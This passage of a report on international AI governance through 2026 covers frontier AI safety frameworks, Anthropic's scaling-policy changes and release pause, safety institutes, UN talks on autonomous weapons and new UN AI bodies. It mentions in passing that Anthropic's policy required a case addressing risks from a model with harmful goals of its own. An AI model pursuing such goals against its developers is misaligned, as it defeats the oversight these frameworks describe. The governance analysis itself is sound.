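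This was far more specific than anything governments had promised about their own conduct. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Governments would give input "as appropriate", and companies could change their approach if they published their reasons. Nobody could impose a penalty. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report, welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

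### How many companies published a framework

The French hosts left any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in time for the meeting out of the Paris programme, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The first audit came from The Midas Project (2025), a small American watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. According to ITU's summary of the group's tracker, six of the sixteen original signatories had fully met the commitments by the deadline, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. The Midas Project named Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that had missed at least one part of the promise.

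More frameworks appeared during 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by December, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, had publicly welcomed the Seoul commitments, so it had no obvious reason to make them look bad.

Published counts of the companies that failed to deliver a framework vary because IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It treats IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*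 (2025) counts eight of twenty, which equals METR's six plus IBM and Samsung. None of the three Chinese signatories had published anything. British ministers had presented Zhipu's signature as evidence that the commitments reached across the divide between the United States and China, but the commitments had no visible effect in that respect.

### What the frameworks commit companies to do

A company can publish a framework that still leaves it free to do as it likes. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that argues for stricter AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. They scored each criterion from 0% (absent) to 100% (exemplary), giving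 firm wording more credit than "may" or "as appropriate". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

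These percentages don't measure compliance with the Seoul text. SaferAI derived its criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, using a scheme that its own staff had helped to write, and it called the benchmark aspirational. It had also helped to draft the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers took each document at face value, so a company could score well for promises it didn't keep. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

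Several of the detailed findings bear directly on what the companies had signed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either "heightened" or "severe". OpenAI and xAI did better by giving figures. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. But no company stated how likely such a disaster would have to be before the company held a model back. Without that probability, even an outsider who knew everything about a model couldn't tell whether it had crossed the threshold.

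OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the highest score on halting development, 50%, while the other eight companies scored 25% or less. Each of the top four had left itself room to continue development. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could continue if a rival's model had the same ability. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both became vaguer. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that sped up AI research to about twice its 2020–2024 pace; it replaced the number with "substantially accelerating". It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. xAI went further. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the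 draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final version without them. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may tighten its practices while simplifying its public documents, but neither company explained its changes, although the Seoul text required them to.

### One threshold from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best company for tracking a single threshold over time, because it published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, other companies modelled theirs on it, and it keeps a public log of changes. The most important threshold here covers AI that can do the work of AI researchers. Such a system could speed up progress so much that every other danger would arrive faster than anyone could test for it.

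If safety measures fell behind, the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic added the threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was AI that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. Once a model reached that level, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

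On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic removed that level, along with the requirement to write an affirmative case and the promise to pause.

Anthropic had serious reasons for easing its rules, though the timing looks bad. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, citing TIME, quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation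 GovAI, add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason never to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome measures.

Anthropic's earlier promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. From 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic had bound itself.

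The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. Steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have slowed without AI's help. Beyond the threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't commit to doing so unilaterally. It commits to delaying a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors are demonstrably safe and it is not.

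In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the company's released models and the most dangerous of its unreleased ones, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It published one in August 2026. Its board and a separate supervisory trust must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous. External review is required only in some cases, and Williams and Freund object that Anthropic is mostly still "grading its own homework". They still came to support the new policy because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody would keep.

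The test came within months. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company assessed, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

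Anthropic paused nine months after it had dropped its promise to do so, and the pause counts in its favour. But it applies to release, whereas the Seoul commitment covers development as well. Version 3.4 of the policy was still in force on 2 December, and Anthropic can presumably end the pause whenever it chooses. Over three years the company defined its threshold more exactly and explained itself more fully, but it also made the threshold less binding. Under the Seoul text, companies that change their approach are expected to publish their reasons, and Anthropic did. The new policy is harder to reconcile with the promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high, because that promise contained no exception for what competitors do.

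### The thresholds governments never proposed

Governments were supposed to help set the thresholds, rather than leave this to companies alone. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced at the end of the Seoul summit that governments would make their own proposals, but these did not appear in Paris, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention thresholds.

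Governments' failure to agree on risk thresholds also weakened the company commitments. Under the Seoul text, a company's thresholds should align with international agreements that its home government has joined. No such agreement exists for frontier AI, so each company has had only its own judgement and its competitors' frameworks to go by. Without a fixed threshold from governments, several companies now define acceptable risk by comparison with other developers, so one company's lower standard can lead the others to lower theirs.

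### The institutes and their network

In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety. They followed through quickly, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but were not among the network's ten founding members. Kenya was a founding member although it had not signed. China was not a member.

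For their first joint test, American, British and Singaporean specialists ran the same evaluations on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, to measure its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. They did this partly to learn whether separate laboratories would get the same results, which is necessary before one government can rely on another's tests. Two further exercises in 2025 covered more languages and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The exercises were useful groundwork, but none of them decided whether a company could release a model.

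The network's members also made some progress on the testing promised at Bletchley, where four large developers had agreed to let governments examine models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had still not given Britain's institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But companies still gave access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

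In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and stressed crime and national security. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new names reflect a narrower purpose, especially in Washington, but the institutes kept testing models. The British one is now working on the standards that Andy Burnham's government wants to take to the G20.

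### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report is the clearest success of the summit series. Governments at Bletchley asked for a shared account, chaired by Bengio, of what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an academic history of British AI policy, recounts that the interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025. About a hundred experts contributed, and some thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio's team published two shorter updates that autumn and the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the following February.

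Governments received the International AI Safety Report they had commissioned, but it is much less clear that they used it, and the hosts of the Paris summit sidelined it. Its mandate is to describe evidence without recommending policies, so it contains no proposals to compare with what ministers did next. Its most definite use so far may be as a record. The 2026 edition cites the company frameworks, METR's comparison of them and SaferAI's scores, which makes it one of the few products of the summits that follow up on another.

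### Why the technical work lasted

Permanent staff explain much of the difference. The institutes have budgets and employees whose work continues whatever the next summit is about, and the British institute also provides the secretariat for Bengio's report. The summits have no equivalent. Velasco and colleagues say the series depends on informal arrangements, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. When France took over from South Korea, no official was responsible for following up on the thresholds.

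Technical work also required less agreement than setting thresholds. Two governments that disagree about regulation can still both want to know whether a model helps people build a biological weapon, and neither gives up anything by finding out. A threshold would have forced them to decide in advance how to respond to the answer, possibly against the interests of their own companies. The American government, for example, kept its testing centre while rejecting global rules. A RUSI commentary co-written by the SaferAI researcher Siméon Campos described the same split in Paris, between technical progress at the side events and fading political interest at the main event.

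Legislators began to build on the company frameworks. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. In those two places at least, part of the Seoul promise now has the legal backing that Bengio thought it would need. But because California can fine companies for breaking their own frameworks, they have a good reason to write vague ones.

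## Why have UN talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty?

Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2014, longer than any other international talks on AI. None of the AI summits tried to write a treaty. The Geneva talks have never been negotiations, because the participants have yet to agree to start any. By November 2026 nearly 100 governments supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but several military powers were against it, which was enough to block it under the forum's consensus rule. That rule doesn't fully explain the lack of a treaty, since the same forum banned blinding laser weapons under it in 1995.

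### How the CCW works

States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, and five separate protocols set the rules for particular weapons: fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after wars. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine.

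A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the United States and Russia could have let other states write one on autonomous weapons and then declined to join. They presumably saw a disadvantage even in that, since other governments would have judged their weapons by the new standard.

The CCW requires consensus even on procedure, whereas many international bodies can settle procedural disputes by majority vote. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus has turned from an aspiration into a requirement "without which action is impossible" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, a report for the pro-treaty group Lex International). In the week before the 2026 Review Conference, for example, two smaller CCW meetings meant to discuss mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting agendas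 because Russia withheld its consent.

### Twelve years of preparation

The parties added autonomous weapons to their programme at the end of 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the Fifth Review Conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. In 2018 the United States and Russia blocked a move to formal talks, according to Politico's *US, Russia block formal talks on whether to ban "killer robots"* (2018). The participants still hadn't agreed on what a fully autonomous weapon was.

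In 2019, the countries in the talks endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. But Klare reports in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that the Sixth Review Conference closed in December 2021 without a conclusive agreement. Amnesty International blamed opposition from Russia and the United States in particular, and campaigners began to say that they might need a separate process.

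The parties tried again in 2023 and gave the expert group a three-year mandate, its longest so far. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Its task was to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning parts of a text that might or might not become a treaty. By December 2025 the experts had provisionally agreed on a definition of these weapons, which they recorded in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The definition would become final only when they agreed on everything else.

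Support for a treaty grew during those years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to the disarmament monitoring project Reaching Critical Will (2025). By early November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counted more than 70 states in favour of negotiations.

More governments than ever wanted a treaty, but the draft they had to build on became weaker. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that American and Russian representatives had removed provisions on ethics and oversight. The group adopted its report in September 2026, and Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a ban, called it "significantly watered down".

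### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, so supporters of a treaty treated the November 2026 meeting as their best chance for some time. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 negotiating days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

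The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute about who could speak. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and not at all if any party complained that they were being political. The United States also objected to these conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty were not working together on everything. Russia blocked the agenda, and the parties continued in informal closed sessions without observers. The same day, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

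Schialer's timetable had the support of a clear majority early in the week, and a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how the wording then changed:

| Time | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" a "protocol", with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives | Brackets around every operative part showed that none was agreed |
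| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules would follow only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol" | The unfamiliar word "framework" went |
| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | A treaty became the expected result instead of the required one |
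| Later still | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a protocol went |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The question of binding force was left for later |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" both went |

By two in the morning, the majority had given up its main demand, but Russia still refused the text. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The word matters because governments negotiate when they intend to commit themselves, whereas they can elaborate a text indefinitely. Russia also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of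 Certain Conventional Weapons".

The expert group will draft its instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Both the group and the parties that receive its work must decide by consensus, so an opponent will be able to block a treaty at either stage.

The main source for the intermediate drafts is Løvold, who works for an organisation that wants a treaty. The rest of the account has wider support. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) described a Friday draft with similar language about developing further rules, and reported that Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments.

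The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward", according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss view has some merit, because the new mandate covers the instrument itself, while the old one covered only elements of an instrument. But that step took three years, and it is as unclear as it was in 2023 whether states will accept any new obligation.

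### Who wanted what

The proposal's seven sponsors led a much larger group. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Late in the night, several of the group's leading members gave way. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, citing Politico, names Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria. A Brazilian diplomat said they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

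Russia did most of the visible blocking. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, relays diplomats' complaints that the Russians were filibustering while the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. Løvold holds both countries responsible and says both got what they wanted. These accounts are compatible, because the United States opposed a binding treaty but was willing to help write something weaker, while Russia resisted even that. It isn't clear whether the United States would have accepted a true negotiating mandate if Russia had dropped its objections, but its own proposal for five years of talks on optional guidelines suggests not.

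Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted them less visibly. France and Germany had joined a call by 50 states in October for a strict negotiating mandate, as Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reported, but they evidently didn't support the treaty that the sponsors had in mind. In Geneva, France wanted a hybrid of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

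Perhaps surprisingly, China and Ukraine both said they would support or accept a new protocol, according to the Guardian. China's offer may be narrow. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it treated an autonomous weapon as unacceptable only if it met several conditions together, including that nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely constrain China. Ukraine's willingness is harder to explain without knowing which rules it would accept, because it depends on increasingly autonomous drones in its war with Russia.

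### The objectors' reasons

Russia and several other states argue that existing law is sufficient because it requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions before an attack, whatever weapon they use. The American government has added that autonomy can help armies meet these requirements, because a more accurate weapon may kill fewer bystanders. It would rather let each state set its own controls in line with existing law.

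The view that existing law is sufficient is reasonable, but supporters of a treaty reply that this law assumes a person who makes a judgement. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the commander remains responsible and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable". The existing rules don't specify how much a commander must know about a target that software will choose later, or how long a weapon may search without supervision. Governments also wrote separate protocols on mines and lasers, although the general laws of war already covered both. A state that accepts current law would seem to have little to lose by signing a treaty that only restated it, as some of the drafts would have done. Objectors would probably answer that even a restatement would give courts and rival governments new wording to use against them.

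Another objection is that nobody has settled which weapons a treaty would cover. Air defence guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles have been in service for decades, and almost no government wants to ban them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a long dispute over the word "lethal". China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep it in the name of the weapons being discussed. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and many others wanted to drop it, partly because the laws of war don't classify weapons by whether they kill. The word could decide whether a treaty covers a drone that destroys only equipment. But the experts had a working definition by the end of 2025, and states usually settle such details during negotiations, so the objection bears more on what a treaty should say than on whether to start negotiating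 one.

Military need is probably the most important reason. In a 2024 paper, Russia argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. A government that expects its enemies to use autonomous weapons will hesitate to give them up, especially when it is hard to check whether a drone has a human operator. The United States said in Geneva that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over such weapons that week, but it was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

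It is unclear how widely these weapons are already used. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts. Swissinfo reported that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm any use when journalists asked them in 2026. If the activists are right, a treaty will become harder to reach over time, because armies rarely give up equipment they have tested and paid for.

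### Why consensus held for blinding lasers

In October 1995 the CCW's First Review Conference, in Vienna, adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States, Russia and China all took part, and any of them could have blocked the protocol.

Sweden had raised the subject of blinding lasers in the 1980s, and the ICRC brought together doctors, lawyers and soldiers to study it. For years the Pentagon resisted a ban because it feared that one would lead to restrictions on other military lasers. Human Rights Watch publicised American programmes that could blind people, and members of Congress objected. In September 1995, just before the conference, the defence secretary, William Perry, announced a policy against lasers specifically designed to blind. China's position was harder to predict because a Chinese company had shown a portable laser weapon for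 sale that year, but China accepted the protocol.

The wording of the protocol on blinding lasers made it easier to accept. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, so armies could keep the ones they valued for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Accidental blinding by those lasers doesn't breach the protocol. Negotiators could prohibit a purpose that nobody needed to defend in public without restricting the technology itself. The protocol also has no inspections.

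Autonomous weapons differ on almost every point from blinding lasers, which were banned in 1995. The lasers were a minor weapon that hardly any army had deployed, and armies had other ways to disable enemy soldiers. Autonomy is a feature that armies can add to drones, missiles and vehicles, and they want it for ordinary reasons, such as continuing an attack after the enemy jams the radio link. It is much harder to find a use of autonomy that is both useless and repellent, and so could be banned. The closest candidates are weapons that target people rather than vehicles, and weapons that nobody can switch off. Relations between the powers were also far better in 1995 than they have been since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

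The comparison suggests that the consensus rule lets opponents block a treaty but doesn't cause their opposition. It also shows that a major power can change its position quickly, as the United States did within weeks in 1995, when domestic politics change and accepting limits would do little military harm. The military disadvantage of accepting limits on autonomous weapons has been growing.

### The voluntary alternative

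While the CCW talks dragged on, some of the same governments agreed on voluntary principles for military AI more generally. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy there and revised it that November.

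| Text | Date | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague | Feb 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US Political Declaration | Feb 2023, revised Nov 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Sept 2024 | 61 at the close of the summit | Yes | No |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Feb 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

Countries that endorse the Political Declaration agree to use military AI in line with international law, test it properly, train the people who operate it and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't prohibit any weapons, but it could still be useful because states have selfish reasons to comply. An army that tests its software badly endangers its own side. The main weakness of the declaration is that each state judges its own compliance.

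Endorsements of these texts fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, which casts doubt on the Geneva objectors' claim that voluntary norms are the realistic option. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that the American and Chinese refusals made other countries more hesitant. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government would be better off if all showed restraint but fears being the only one that does.

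American policy had also changed. A commission of experts that advised the summits had recommended that humans remain responsible for a system throughout its life and that countries hold a permanent international dialogue. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* contrasts this advice with the Trump administration's 2025 security strategy, which promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, and with a January 2026 Pentagon plan to adopt AI faster. Within three years, the United States had gone from writing the leading voluntary text to refusing a similar one, which makes it hard to believe that its preference for voluntary norms in the CCW is entirely sincere.

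### A treaty without the objectors

The majority could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where states vote. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* notes that the Assembly is more flexible and has passed resolutions encouraging further dialogue. In 2023, 164 states supported an Austrian resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC, and another received 163 votes in October 2026. These numbers exaggerate the support for a treaty. Resolutions are soft law, and a few weeks after the October vote, only about 100 states wanted negotiations on binding rules or were open to them.

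The General Assembly has adopted a blocked treaty before. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. There is no finished text on autonomous weapons, so the Assembly would first have to set up negotiations.

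Governments could also leave the UN framework, as they did over landmines. In May 1996 CCW member states tightened the convention's rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. That October Canada invited willing states to sign a treaty banning them by the end of the following year. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a vote, and 122 countries signed in December 1997. The process took 14 months, which supports the view of Bonnie Docherty, an arms specialist at Human Rights Watch, that a treaty can take as little as 15 months. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions used the same method in 2008.

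The landmine treaty reduced the use of a weapon that most armies could do without, even though the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, legal trade almost stopped, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. For a time even the United States largely followed the treaty. But Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty because their governments came to think they needed the mines.

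An equivalent treaty on autonomous weapons would start from a weaker position than the landmine ban did. Britain, France and Germany all joined that ban, but in Geneva they resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. A treaty without them would leave out most of Europe's military industry as well as the great powers. It would do little to restrain the contest between the United States, Russia and China, which is likely to produce the most advanced systems.

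A treaty without Russia or the United States could still help limit the spread of cheaper weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for a treaty, points out that armed groups and criminals can already buy or build some autonomous weapons. Members could agree to control exports and prosecute companies that supply them, and a stigma might discourage investors in other countries. These benefits would be larger if Russia and the United States signed.

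Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare such a process in parallel, and the CCW's new mandate does not prevent them. Governments could keep attending the expert group until 2028 while they draft a treaty elsewhere. Countries that object could no longer block the drafting, though they could still refuse to join the treaty.

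## What have the UN and the Council of Europe set up, and what can it do?

The United Nations and the Council of Europe kept building AI institutions while the summits moved away from safety. The UN now has a scientific panel and a yearly forum open to all 193 member states. The Council of Europe has the first binding treaty on AI, although it is not yet in force. China is setting up its own organisation, and 29 countries have signed the founding agreement. None of these institutions can order a company to stop training or releasing a model.

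### From two resolutions to two new bodies

In 2024 the United States and China each brought a resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly, and each supported the other's. The American one, in March, urged governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to help poorer countries share in its benefits. The Chinese one, in July, was about capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, computing and institutions that a country needs to develop and use AI itself. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. They were easy to support because they were non-binding and didn't cover military AI.

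The new bodies came from a separate process that began in 2023, when António Guterres convened an expert group, the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, to propose options for global governance. The group recommended an independent scientific body and a regular policy dialogue (Camelli and de Mooij, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). Inclusion was a large part of the case for using the UN, since 118 countries took no part in the main international AI initiatives. In September 2024 member states endorsed both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation.

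This was a modest result compared with academics' proposals for AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency and of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that when governments held concrete discussions in 2024, they had no appetite for anything so ambitious and no money for it. He was the advisory body's principal researcher, so he saw the process firsthand.

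In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the two bodies through resolution 79/325, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together for two days a year, alongside an existing UN meeting. Its format rules out negotiation. The Assembly gave it no new money from the regular UN budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and borrowed staff.

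### The American objection

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. Guterres had recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. According to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

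The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine's complaint was narrower than the American one. It objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his ties to the Russian state. He runs an AI research institute at the Russian bank Sberbank.

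The Trump administration objected to governing AI through the UN at all. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. At the New Delhi summit he dismissed the UN's dialogue as a bureaucratic monster, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a survey by DENIC, the registry for German internet addresses. The administration mainly argues that AI governance lies outside the UN's competence and that international bureaucracy would slow innovation.

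This objection is hard to defend as a description of what the UN has built so far, because the panel writes reports, the Dialogue holds discussions, and neither can make a rule. It is more plausible as a worry about what the two bodies might become. Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with annexes for governments to negotiate, including a common testing framework for frontier models and thresholds for disclosure. When the panel first met, in Madrid in April 2026, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, complained that five American corporations dominated AI and asked for advice on overcoming this "silent colonialism". A government that wants those corporations to keep their lead has reason to resist the two bodies early.

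The United States still sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, to the first Dialogue, where she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

### What the first Dialogue produced

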